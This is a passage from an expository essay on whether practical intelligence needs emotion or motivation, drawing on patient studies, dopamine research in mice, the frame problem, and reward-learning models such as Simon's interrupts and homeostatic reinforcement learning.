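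The patients may have done well at this game because they were ready to keep taking risks, not because they reasoned better than anyone else. A person who took every risk offered would play it perfectly. The same readiness could explain why these patients had all done badly at the gambling task, where attractive risks lose money.

The coin game results also conflict with one explanation of the patients' poor card play, that they give too much weight to the latest result. In the coin game, the patients bet almost equally often after wins and losses. The explanation might still apply to the card game, because players there have to learn the odds from results, while players in the coin game knew them from the start. Shiv and colleagues say they do not know whether emotion helps when the odds are unknown and does harm when they are known.

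### The follow-up

Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara (2005), in *The dark side of emotion in decision-making*, gave the game to 32 people in treatment for drug or alcohol dependence. The participants bet in 80.9 per cent of rounds and finished with an average of $27.20. This was about $3 more than would be expected from their rate of betting, so they too seem to have been lucky.

The researchers also consider whether healthy players had miscalculated the bet's value. Someone who subtracts the dollar stake from the prize but forgets that keeping the dollar gains nothing would value the bet at 1/2 × ($2.50 − $1), or 75 cents, and think it worse than keeping the dollar. The researchers reply that such a person would have avoided betting from the first round on, whereas healthy players bet often at first. This makes a fixed miscalculation unlikely, but the players could still have developed a mistaken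 belief during the game.

The follow-up seems to reuse participants from the first study, so it is not an independent repeat. Its healthy group has the same size, rate of betting and average winnings as the first study's, and its 12 brain-damaged patients appear to be the original group without the three who had amygdala damage. Those 12 finished with $24.60 on average, which was no longer significantly more than the healthy group by the usual statistical standard, but the difference in betting remained significant. If they are the same people, the three missing patients must have averaged about $30, mostly through lucky tosses.

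The advantage, whatever its size, did not extend to the patients' lives. In *Baba Shiv*, from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Shiv says that being less emotional can help in certain situations, but stresses that brain damage affecting emotion harms people's lives.

### Ranking without feeling

The people with autonomic failure had lost some of the bodily reactions that accompany emotion, but nothing suggests that they had stopped having emotions. Their success is evidence against the claim that good choices need live feedback from the autonomic nerves, but it does not show that people can choose well without any affect.

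The patients in the coin game come closer to that condition, but their emotion was only reduced, and they succeeded at a game with simple, known odds. In such a game, feelings about the last toss seem to make choices worse. The patients did badly at cards and in daily life, so people may need affect to learn what is good for them from scattered and uncertain results. Other effects of the brain damage could also explain those failures.

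Four of the patients in the coin game had damage to the brain areas that represent the body, and they too had done badly at the gambling task. This gives some support to the as-if loop, because damage to these areas seems to do more harm than losing the body's signals. But if the brain can manage without those signals, the loop's simulation of them may be useful mainly as a record of how good or bad each option has been. Such a record is valuation and need not involve feeling anything.

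*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* criticises Damasio's theory for routing decisions through the body after the brain has already evaluated the situation. His example is a squirrel that sees a cat, feels a jolt in its body and runs, without calculating costs and benefits. But the squirrel's brain must already have registered the cat as bad for its body to react differently to a cat than to a leaf. The jolt might make the squirrel run sooner, but it can't be the first thing that ranks running above staying.

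These experiments therefore don't count against the claim that decisions need valuation, partly because none of them tested it. The players had to prefer winning money to losing it to have any reason to choose one deck over another or to bet on the coin. Testing what happens without that preference would require people who have stopped caring whether they win.

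## People and animals that lost motivation itself

In 1981, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described a patient who did almost nothing after a wasp sting damaged both sides of the brain. The patient was not weak and still had good intellectual abilities. A second patient, injured by carbon monoxide, was just as inactive but acted properly when told what to do. Neurologists call this condition *auto-activation deficit*. People with it start almost nothing unprompted but can still act and reason when asked. They come much closer to having no drive at all than Elliot, who kept starting businesses.

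Michel Habib prefers an older name, "athymhormia", which two French psychiatrists coined in 1922 from Greek words for feeling and impulse. His paper *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004) collects many of the known cases.

### Left alone

One of these people is a 19-year-old woman. Her parents left her to rest on a bench in a village square in Corsica one morning, and she was still sitting there after sunset. On another day she lay under an umbrella on a beach and did not move when the shade did. She was badly sunburnt, although she had felt the heat, according to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*.

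The man in that article's title dived into his swimming pool, took a few strokes, stopped and sank. Mr M realised he was drowning and knew a few strong kicks would save him, but he did not kick until he saw his daughter dive in. He told his family afterwards that he just hadn't wanted to swim anymore. Doctors found two large tumours in his brain.

Mr M's case is roughly what Hume's theory predicts. He knew what was happening and how to stop it, but the knowledge did not move him, and he said that a desire was missing. Korsgaard could reply that he still wanted to live but, like the man with toothache in her example, was not moved to do what that required. Mr M's remark doesn't settle which explanation is right, because people can be wrong about why they failed to act.

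Habib followed another patient, a 60-year-old university professor, for more than seven years. The professor used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening, reading and good food. After several small strokes he lost interest in all of it. He never began a conversation with his neurologist, but sat silently until the first question came and then answered briefly and sensibly. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always replied, "no idea, no question, no thought at all".

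Many of these patients describe their minds as empty. They might have had thoughts and forgotten them, but the reports are similar across patients and fit how they behave. If the reports are accurate, the patients' problem starts well before movement. Thinking of something to do is also something a person has to start, so someone can reason well when questioned and still never form a plan.

The mental emptiness is not always complete. One of Laplane's first patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until he reached a multiple of nine. Habib considers such compulsions not an essential part of the condition. Still, they show that some patients can start a mental activity on their own, even though it serves no purpose.

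The professor still did some of his teaching and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. He said he did things "just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm", and that he ate only on principle. Nagel's followers could accept this and say that his belief about what he ought to do moved him without any desire. A Humean would say that he still had a calm desire to do his duty. Either way, he could act without enthusiasm, but he did far less than before.

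### The damage and the test scores

The injuries are usually in the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain that help start and control movement, among other functions. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reported damage on both sides of the brain in three patients, mainly in a part called the globus pallidus. The professor's strokes had damaged a different part, the caudate nucleus. *Loss of psychic self-activation with bithalamic infarction* (Bogousslavsky, Regli and colleagues, 1991) described two people whose strokes had affected the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex.

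Habib proposes that these places belong to one circuit. It runs from the inner surface of the frontal lobes through the basal ganglia and the thalamus and back, and it turns the emotional value of things into action. Each side of the brain has a copy, and Habib thinks a lasting loss of drive usually requires damage to both. One of his patients had a stroke in the right caudate nucleus but developed the condition only years later, after a second stroke damaged the fibres leading to the left caudate nucleus.

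Laplane and his colleagues described their three patients' intellectual capacities as normal. The professor's memory was intact and his intellectual level was high. But he did very badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Elliot had passed easily. After 50 attempts he had not found the first sorting rule. The strokes may have damaged a particular kind of reasoning, or the professor may not have tried many ideas. A test that requires people to keep guessing partly measures drive. Scientific American reports that patients pass tests of intelligence and memory as long as the examiner keeps urging them on.

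Other patients have clearer intellectual problems. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who, after a stroke, no longer started activities on their own, but who also had trouble with planning and control and produced false memories. The cases therefore show that a person can lose drive and keep most of their intellect, but not that this is usual.

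### KD and the traffic lights

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes in unusual detail KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides. He recovered physically within days, and three neurologists found nothing wrong with his movements. His IQ was normal and he was not depressed.

But KD, who had been outgoing, no longer cared to see people. He lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

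The researchers tested whether rewards still affected him. In one game, KD looked at a red light that turned amber and then green, after which he had to look at a target as fast as possible. The amber light lasted about three-quarters of a second, but the exact time varied. If he moved his eyes *t* milliseconds after the green light, he won:

150 × e^(−t/100) pence

An instant response to the green light won 150p, and one after 200 milliseconds won about 20p. People need roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a light, so anyone who waited for green could win only a little. To win more, they had to guess when green was coming and start early, but moving before green cost 10p.

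Guessing when green would appear earned more on average than waiting for it, despite the risk of a 10p fine. Healthy men's early eye movements clustered around 63 milliseconds after green, which earned about 80p. Someone who managed this half the time and was fined the other half would average (80 − 10)/2, or 35p. KD typically responded 248 milliseconds after green and won about 13p.

In a second game, KD had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right. Only one side paid, and the paying side changed every 10 to 14 turns. Healthy people looked slightly faster at targets on the side that paid.

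KD then took levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, a chemical messenger important for motivation and movement. He later switched to ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

| | Early eye movements | Average win | Time to look at paying side | Time to look at other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 42% | 18p | 206 ms | 219 ms |
| KD, untreated | 8% | 14p | 235 ms | 236 ms |
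| KD on levodopa | 33% | 23p | 206 ms | 242 ms |
| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 183 ms | 208 ms |

The levodopa figures come from the 24th week of treatment for the first game and the 12th for the second. Practice doesn't explain the whole improvement, because KD's average win fell back to just under 14p during four weeks without medication between the two drugs, and the difference between the two sides was no longer significant.

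On ropinirole, KD also talked more freely, took an interest in events and found a job. He had presumably kept the ability to apply for work while he sat at home, since the drug had not taught it to him. But he was only one patient, and unlike some of the healthy men, he was not tested against a placebo.

Caution could also explain his reluctance to guess in the first game, but Adam and colleagues point out that it would not explain his behavior in the second, which had no penalty.

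### Reacting to money without working for it

KD's results don't show what he had lost. Money may no longer have mattered to him, which would be a failure of valuation. Or he may still have ranked winning above not winning, but the ranking didn't make him move any faster.

*Disconnecting force from money* (2008) separates these possibilities. In one task, researchers told patients with auto-activation deficit how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In another, the amount of money the patients could win depended on how hard they squeezed. Healthy people squeeze harder when more money is at stake, as *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* recently confirmed in 29 people.

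The patients could follow instructions about how hard to squeeze as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease. Their skin also reacted to the sums of money much as the comparison group's did, and Damasio's group took this kind of response as a sign of a somatic marker. Despite this response, the patients did not squeeze harder for larger sums.

A skin response may reflect only that the stakes are high, so it doesn't prove that the patients valued the money normally. But the result fits Levy and Dubois's proposal, described in *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, that these patients still process the emotional side of a situation but rewards no longer set off behaviour. If so, practical intelligence requires both ranking outcomes and connecting that ranking to action.

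### Is it worth the effort?

Milder apathy is common in Parkinson's disease and other brain disorders, and researchers now often study it as a decision about effort. On the simplest version of this idea, a person acts when:

value of the reward − cost of the effort > 0

Suppose that having music at home is worth 10 to someone, and that he weighs the effort of connecting the equipment at 6. He will connect it. If the music comes to be worth only 5, or if it is still worth 10 but he now weighs the effort at 12, he will leave the equipment in its box, and his flatmates will see the same behaviour in either case.

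*Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* cites evidence that people with Parkinson's disease will make more effort for the same reward when they are taking their dopamine medication. The paper suggests that the medication may make people less deterred by effort as well as more sensitive to rewards.

People's pupils widen when they expect a reward. *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy* found that this response was weaker in more apathetic patients, but only when they were on medication and had to make a quick eye movement to get the reward. The need for a movement suggests that apathy concerns acting for rewards more than noticing them. The need for medication is harder to explain if apathy is simply a shortage of dopamine.

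Unwillingness is also hard to tell from inability. Patients with Huntington's disease often develop apathy alongside involuntary movements and cognitive decline (*The effect of Huntington's disease on cognitive and physical motivation*, 2024). Someone who finds a task harder than other people do may have a good reason to refuse it.

### Mice that starve beside food

Experiments on animals can remove dopamine much more selectively than a stroke. In 1995, Zhou and Palmiter bred mice without a working gene for an enzyme needed to make dopamine. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that the mice seemed normal at birth, but moved and ate less and less, and died at about three weeks old. Injections of levodopa saved them. Raising dopamine in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that includes the caudate nucleus, to a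 tenth of its normal level was enough for them to eat normally.

Poor movement alone can't explain why the mice starved. *Serotonin and Dopamine Mimic Glucose-Induced Reinforcement in C. elegans* reports that when researchers restored the missing gene mainly in the lower part of the striatum, the mice ate and survived although their movement did not improve.

Physical difficulty with eating may partly explain why dopamine-deficient mice eat less. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that mice that had gone up to 72 hours without levodopa visited their food about as often as normal mice, and for about as long, but ate less. They also had difficulty with hard pellets and needed a soft gel. The researchers concluded that these mice had not lost their motivation to eat.

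Researchers also disagree about whether the mice can learn. *Dopamine, behavior, and addiction* argues that they starve because they never learn to look for food, and that they don't learn to seek other rewards either. Robinson and colleagues tested this in 2005 by giving dopamine-deficient mice caffeine, which makes them active without restoring their dopamine, and training them in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. When the mice later received levodopa, their choices showed that they had learned where the food was but had lacked the motivation to get it.

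Dopamine probably does help animals learn about rewards, although Robinson's mice managed some of that learning without it. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes mice whose dopamine cells could not fire in normal bursts. These mice were worse at learning mazes and other tasks, and poor performance alone did not explain the difference.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses these experiments to distinguish *liking*, the pleasure of getting something, from *wanting*, the motivation to go after it. People mostly want what they like, so it is easy to assume that pleasure motivates them.

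*Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease* summarises evidence that animals without dopamine lose the motivation to seek food, but not the pleasure of eating it, which researchers once thought dopamine produced. Animals that have lost dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward, still react to pleasant food as if they enjoy it. Mice that make no dopamine still strongly prefer sugar to water.

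Those mice can still rank sugar above water, so they have some valuation. They also have some motivation, since they have to drink to show a preference. But they can't keep themselves alive without treatment.

Wanting and liking are harder to separate in the human patients, who often seem to have lost both. One of Habib's first patients, a retired police officer, never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without it. When a meal came, he seemed as satisfied with dishes he used to dislike as with his old favourites. A retired teacher called her nephew's death "quite tragic" but "not such a big deal", although it would once have devastated her. Habib thinks patients may still have feelings they no longer show, but the teacher said hers had changed.

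Feeling and drive often fade together, so we can't tell from the patients' inactivity which of the two people need in order to act. The mice are better evidence. If their reactions to sweet food are a fair sign of pleasure, they could still feel pleasure, but it wasn't enough to keep them fed.

### Borrowing someone else's drive

Patients can still do a lot when other people prompt them. Mr M ate, dressed and showered when his family told him to. A travelling salesman with damage to the thalamus got up each morning when someone encouraged him, then went back to bed or sat in an armchair all day. He stopped any activity as soon as the encouragement stopped.

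A prompt gives the patient a goal and a reason to begin, but someone else has to notice that it is time for dinner. He and his family together may manage his life fairly well, although he could not do it alone. A language model that waits for a user's prompt depends on other people in a similar way.

The patients' compliance also shows that they have not lost all motivation. Mr M is disposed to get dressed when his wife tells him to, and that disposition may count as a desire in Michael Smith's broad sense. Habib adds that prompting sometimes fails. The cases therefore can't prove Hume's claim that a mind without any desire would do nothing, but they do show that people do less as their motivation weakens.

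Motivation can also return without restoring the ability to plan. LD, a 26-year-old kitchen assistant, lost nearly all initiative after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, tested him over three years. Between the second and third years, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent, and he began choosing films and going shopping. But his reasoning and memory scores hardly changed, and he still relied on other people for anything complicated.

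His case is also a warning against generalising from KD. Levodopa did nothing for LD, even at 750 milligrams a day.

### Having an intellect and developing one

Patients like the professor are rare, even among people with damage in the same places. Bhatia and Marsden (1994), in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, reviewed published cases and found a marked loss of initiative in 28 per cent of people with damage to the caudate nucleus, but only 10 per cent of those with damage to the lentiform nucleus, which contains the globus pallidus. Almost half of the people with lentiform damage had dystonia, in which muscles contract involuntarily, so some patients may do little because moving is physically difficult. This is unlikely for KD, whose examinations were normal, but LD had severe dystonia.

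A more basic limit is that the professor, the police officer and the salesman had all lived active lives before they fell ill. They learned to speak, read and do their jobs during decades in which they were curious, hungry and ambitious. Their cases show that someone can keep an intellect after losing most of their drive, but not that anyone could develop one with so little drive.

There are reasons to doubt that a child without motivation could develop practical intelligence. Children learn a great deal by doing things nobody asked them to do, such as pulling a saucepan out of a cupboard to see what noise it makes. Programmers sometimes give learning programs extra rewards for exploring, for much the same reason. A child who sat still until an adult spoke would miss most of this practice. Constant prompting from an adult might make up for some of it, but no case of this kind shows how much.

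Earlier motivation may have left some of the dopamine-deficient mice with habits that outlasted it. The mice that kept visiting their food had received levodopa before the researchers withdrew it, so they had already had the chance to learn to feed themselves. Untreated pups died around the age when they would have had to start feeding themselves. But the treated mice may also have had a little dopamine left, and finding food in a cage is a very small part of what an intellect does.

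## What emotion does in a decision, and what else could do it

The patients and the mice show what happens when part of the brain's motivational system fails, but not what emotion contributes when the system works. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several jobs for emotion. It might cut an unmanageable number of options down to a few, or interrupt one task when another becomes urgent. It might also give animals goals that take little genetic information to specify. If something without feelings could do these jobs too, practical intelligence would depend on the jobs but not on emotion.

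### The frame problem

The case for the first job starts from a puzzle in early AI. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe the effects of actions in formal logic. A program that dials a phone number needs a statement that the call will make another phone ring. It also needs a statement that dialling doesn't change the number, because logic alone doesn't guarantee that. A programmer can add this second kind of statement, called a frame axiom, but dialling also leaves the furniture, the weather and almost everything else unchanged, and nobody can list everything an action doesn't change. According to Seager, researchers now generally agree that they have solved this original frame problem by building in the assumption that things stay the same unless something acts on them directly.

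The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor saw a broader problem behind it. People know an enormous number of facts, but only a few bear on any one decision. Someone who checked every fact for relevance would never decide.

The possible consequences of an action also multiply quickly. Suppose a person considers ten actions, then ten consequences of each, then ten consequences of each of those, and so on for five levels in all. She will have 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 things to think about. If she keeps only the two most promising branches from each point, she will have 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62. But to do this, she has to know which branches to drop before exploring them.

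Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, adds that people have to recognise what situation they are in. An empty milk carton matters to a woman in a supermarket with money in her purse, but not if she is about to go on holiday or if an earthquake begins. Ransom thinks recognising the situation is much harder than choosing well once you know what it is, because no manageable set of rules could cover every situation a person might meet.

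### Emotion as a way to narrow the search

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions save people from this paralysis by making a few facts stand out. His article on emotion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Othello. Iago draws Othello's attention to his wife's friendship with Cassio and to a lost handkerchief, and suggests some questions, without telling him what to conclude about her. Once Othello is jealous, conclusions he would not have considered before seem compelling to him.

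Othello's jealousy narrows his search to the wrong facts, so the example supports the claim that emotion directs attention but doesn't show that it directs attention well.

De Sousa thinks emotions can narrow the search quickly because, like perception, they ignore much of what a person knows. Fodor called this property *encapsulation*. Someone may know that flying is the safest way to travel and still be afraid on the plane, because that knowledge doesn't affect the fear. A process that uses so few facts can easily find the relevant ones.

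Majeed, in *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?*, points out that de Sousa's claim is stronger than Damasio's. Damasio describes decisions that people could make without emotion, but too slowly, such as Elliot's choice of a restaurant, while de Sousa describes a problem that nobody could solve in practice without emotion, because there is always too much information to go through. But de Sousa's argument shows only that some quick process must narrow the search, not that the process must be an emotion.

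The philosopher Dylan Evans developed de Sousa's idea into what he called the *search hypothesis*. Ransom explains it with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's picture of problem solving, in which a decision is a tree whose branches are actions and their consequences. The person needs a rule for choosing which branch to explore next and a test for when to stop, and Evans thinks emotions supply both. For example, a man who considers telling his boss what he thinks of her might imagine her face, feel dread, and drop the idea without working out what would happen to his mortgage.

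Ransom replies that Evans explains the test but not the rule. People's feelings about an option usually depend on its consequences, so they can't use those feelings to decide which consequences to explore first. The rule would work only for options they already had feelings about, perhaps from having tried them before. De Sousa agrees in his encyclopedia article that the hypothesis still needs an account of which emotional mechanisms could play this role.

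### How much of the problem emotion solves

Ransom accepts that emotions help people choose within a familiar situation, but only as one shortcut among several. Most people never consider going to work by private helicopter because they don't have one, not because they would dislike it. Some decisions also arouse no emotion, even in people who care about the result. And people often act against their feelings, as when they pay to be frightened by horror films or refuse cigarettes they would enjoy.

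Ransom thinks emotions don't help us recognise a situation, because the brain must recognise it before it can produce the right feeling, and by then it has already solved the hard part. A knife is useful when someone is making supper and frightening when a stranger is holding it. Darwin noticed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, though neither soup nor beards are. Ransom also replies to the objection that a rabbit runs from a hawk without first working out its situation. He says that few things are as simple for people as hawks are for rabbits, and that a reflex isn't the flexible intelligence we are trying to explain.

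This argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that recognition and feeling are separate steps. Someone who sees the soup in the beard might feel disgust immediately, through a single learned response to the combination. Majeed similarly argues that emotional processes can be quick and still take some account of what a person knows. But if such a learned response is enough, a machine could have one too, without having to feel anything. Ransom also wrote before language models, which now handle many changes of subject and situation that earlier programs could not.

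The dispute about people continues. *The frame problem between cognition, emotions, and decision-making* (2026) re-examines how far emotions can explain why people pick out what is relevant so efficiently.

### A learner without a body

A very simple program can do for decks of cards what a somatic marker is supposed to do. It keeps one number, V, for each deck, as its estimate of what a card from that deck is worth. After each card, it changes the estimate by this rule:

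new V = V + 0.1 × (r − V)

Here r is the amount the card won or lost. The rule moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result.

Suppose the program starts both estimates at zero and turns over ten cards from each of decks B and D of the Iowa Gambling Task. Each card pays $100 in deck B and $50 in deck D. If the penalty comes on the tenth card, that card produces a net loss of $1,150 in deck B and $200 in deck D.

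| Cards turned over | Estimate for deck B | Estimate for deck D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +10 | +5 |
| 2 | +19 | +9.5 |
| 9 | +61.3 | +30.6 |
| 10 | −59.9 | +7.6 |

For nine cards, the program rates deck B higher, as many healthy players seem to. After the tenth, it rates deck D higher and picks that. It rules out deck B using only the low number attached to that deck. It has no body, does not reason about the future, and does not remember the penalty.

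It also does well when it chooses its own cards. Suppose it begins with deck B and always picks the deck with the higher estimate. It takes ten cards from B, moves to D when its estimate for B falls below zero, and never goes back. If both decks keep repeating the same ten cards, it finishes 100 cards with a profit of $2,000.

Reversing the sign of r makes the program treat every dollar lost as a gain. After ten cards from each deck, its estimates are +59.9 for B and −7.6 for D, so it picks B. It has learned just as well as before, but it now steadily loses money. Nothing in the rule favours winning money over losing it. The program needs some value of r, because without one its estimates would never change and it would have no basis for choosing. But r comes from the programmer, and the learning rule cannot correct it. Hume argued similarly that reason can correct a person's belief about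 how to get something but not the wish to have it.

This example leaves out most of what makes real decisions hard. The program chooses between two decks it is given, so it never has to think of an option or recognise that it is playing cards. It stores a separate number for each deck, so what it learns about deck B would not affect how it treats a similar deck, whereas a person who has lost money to one dishonest partner can be more careful with the next. Once the program has abandoned deck B, it would never find out if that deck improved.

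The program also gives recent cards a lot of weight. If someone makes it turn over nine more winning cards from each deck, its estimates rise to about +38 for B and +34 for D, which puts B ahead again just before the next penalty. Stout and colleagues found the same fault in the patients' play, but this program has no emotions. Changing 0.1 to 0.01 fixes the fault in this case, giving estimates of about 6.0 for B and 6.4 for D.

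More powerful programs can narrow a search through options they have never tried. *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* describes how AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that play board games, do this. One output of the neural network suggests promising moves, and another estimates the probability of winning from a position. The program uses both to decide which lines of play to explore. Go has 361 possible opening moves, and no player could follow every branch from there. The outputs narrow the search, as Evans proposed emotions do, but only within one game. A Go program doesn't need to notice events outside the game, such as a fire in the building.

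### Simon's interrupt

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, proposed that emotion serves to notice emergencies, such as a fire. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had complained in 1963 that human thinking is bound up with feelings and serves many motives at once, whereas computer programs had no feelings and seemed to pursue a single goal. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Simon tried to show how a theory of the mind as an information processor could include both feelings and multiple motives.

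Simon assumes the mind can attend to only a few things at a time. It can still have many goals, because they can wait in a queue. A man who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish the letter and then eat. One goal can also include several conditions. Simon gives the example of a gentleman who wants roast beef, but wants it cooked, legally obtained and eaten with a knife and fork, and wants to be dressed for dinner.

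The mind also needs rules for when to stop working on a goal. Simon suggests that it stops when it succeeds, when the result is good enough, when it has spent too long, or when it has tried everything it knows. He calls the last two "impatience" and "discouragement", but a program could follow both rules with only a clock and a list of methods to try. Such a rule would have helped Elliot, who spent a whole afternoon deciding how to sort his papers.

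Simon says that none of this requires a special mechanism for emotion. But a queue doesn't work when something can't wait. If the letter-writer smells smoke, he must stop writing immediately. The mind therefore needs an interrupt system that keeps watching for urgent events while the rest of the mind works, and that can set the current task aside.

Simon lists three sources of interruption: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs, and thoughts that cause anxiety. A bodily need becomes more pressing with time and interrupts when it crosses a threshold. For example, if thirst rises by 10 points an hour, hunger rises by 3, and both have a threshold of 60, thirst will interrupt after 6 hours and hunger after 20.

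Simon identifies emotion with this interrupt system. This explains why people learning to ride a bicycle become less anxious as they improve. A beginner keeps breaking off her conversation to look at the road, but with practice she interrupts herself less. He suggests that people are emotional with each other because other people are the most unpredictable part of their surroundings and often need an immediate response.

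The theory also fits the young woman who stayed on the beach in Corsica until she was badly sunburnt. Simon treats noticing a problem and interrupting the current activity as separate requirements. She had felt the heat, but it did not interrupt what she was doing, so she seems to have lost only the ability to be interrupted.

Simon makes a strong case that an agent needs some kind of interrupt if it can do only a few things at once and has needs with deadlines in an unpredictable world. Without one, it will sooner or later come to harm. He doesn't show that the agent must also feel anything. He assumes that bodily arousal and felt emotion usually result from the interruption, and largely sets them aside. Ordinary computers have interrupts too. When someone presses a key, the processor suspends its current program to deal with it, and nobody thinks the computer feels anything. An interrupt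 does need some ranking of the new event against the current task, which is again valuation.

AI researchers sometimes cite Simon for more than this. In *Emotions*, Ventura (2009) combines Simon's theory with evidence from Damasio's patients to argue that AI neglected emotion, and that this may be why general intelligence had not been achieved. But Ventura considers only how emotion affects thinking, not how it feels, and he says the evidence shows that emotion and intelligence are inseparable "as far as human intelligence is concerned". His argument gives engineers a reason to study how people decide, but it does not show that every intelligent machine must work the same way.

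### Goals that genes could specify

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls explains emotion by what it does for genes. A monkey's genes could in theory specify every movement it needs to get fruit, but no two trees have the same branches. In *Emotion and decision-making explained* (2014), Rolls argues that it is better for genes to specify the goal and let the animal learn how to reach it. Genes can do this by making sweet tastes rewarding, for instance. This takes less genetic information and leaves less room for error. The animal can also adapt if its surroundings change.

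Rolls defines emotions as the states that rewards and punishments produce, including those that follow when an expected reward doesn't come. On this definition, a frightened animal's automatic freezing is not itself an emotion, because a reflex needs no goal. A goal has to keep influencing the animal until the animal reaches it. For example, a monkey that finds no fruit in one tree stays hungry and frustrated, and tries another.

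An agent with several goals also has to switch between them. Rolls says that genes scale the values of different rewards so that an animal pursues each often enough. A food also becomes less rewarding as the animal eats it, which encourages the animal to switch to something else.

*Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria* applies a similar idea to a machine that chooses between playing Go, playing chess and chatting. After each game, the machine rates the experience. A game might count as boring if the machine's estimated chance of winning stayed above 70 per cent throughout, and as challenging if the chance fell very low at some point. The machine then adjusts how often it picks each activity until its mix of experiences matches a preferred mix, which the paper calls its "character".

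The paper claims that any AI at or above human level would need emotional states, and that brute calculation can't replace them because nobody can compute the best use of a whole lifetime. But the "emotions" in its design are numbers that a program calculates from the record of a game. Simon had described an even simpler method, a fixed timetable that gives each goal its turn. It would cope badly with surprises, but it shows that agents can divide their time in more than one way.

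Rolls also disagrees with Damasio about the body's role. He thinks that once the brain has worked out what things are worth, sending a signal out to the body and back would only lose information and add noise. So even a theory that puts emotion at the centre of decisions can do without somatic markers.

Rolls's account explains why animals have the goals they do, but it addresses a problem specific to evolution. Genes can influence behaviour only by building a brain, whereas a programmer can write the reward directly into the code. Rolls also describes a second system in people, based on reasoning and language, which can make long plans and reject a built-in reward for the sake of the person's long-term interests. Hume would say that this system also needs a desire to motivate it. Still, if Rolls is right, people can pursue ends that their genes did not specify.

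### Rewards that the designer did not ask for

A learner often does better with several rewards, including some that its designer doesn't care about. This is the best argument against the idea that one reward is enough, which the simple card-playing program suggests. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto tested this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They distinguished the designer's measure of success from the reward that the agent learns from, then tried many rewards on simulated agents to find those that produced the most success.

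In one experiment, an agent had to find food and water in different corners of a small grid, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The designer measured success only by how long the agent spent not hungry. Yet the most successful agents learned from rewards that also depended on thirst, which in effect gave them a second drive.

In another experiment, food was inside boxes that the agent had to learn to open. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through the agent's life. An agent that learned only from eating had no reason to practise before then. Agents that also received a reward connected with opening boxes learned the skill early and were ready when the food came.

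These experiments show that drives for things other than the final goal can be very useful to an agent with limited time to learn, but not that such drives are necessary. An agent that understood its world well enough would treat water and practice as instrumental goals. It would drink so that it could eat, and would practise opening boxes in case it needed to later. The extra rewards make up for an agent's lack of foresight, so a better planner should need fewer of them. Which rewards help also depends on the task. A machine that made paperclips might learn faster with a reward for finding wire.

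### Reward as a return to balance

The value of a meal to a living thing depends on how hungry it is. A learner that earned one point for every meal would keep eating until it made itself ill. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin addressed this problem in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). *Homeostasis* is the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits.

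Their agent has several internal quantities. Each has a current level, h, and an ideal level, h*. The agent's overall drive, D, measures how far it is from the ideal:

D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The symbol Σ means adding up the result for every quantity, and the numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D before − D after

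If n and m are both 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the ideal. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal that supplies 3 units of food reduces the drive to 4, so the reward is 1. If the animal drinks its 4 units of water first, its drive falls to 3, and the same meal then gives a reward of 3. If the animal is short of nothing and eats the same meal anyway, its drive rises from 0 to 3, so the reward is −3.

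Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, if an agent gives earlier rewards more weight, the same behavior earns it the most reward and keeps it closest to its ideal internal state. This explains how an animal can keep itself alive just by pursuing rewards.

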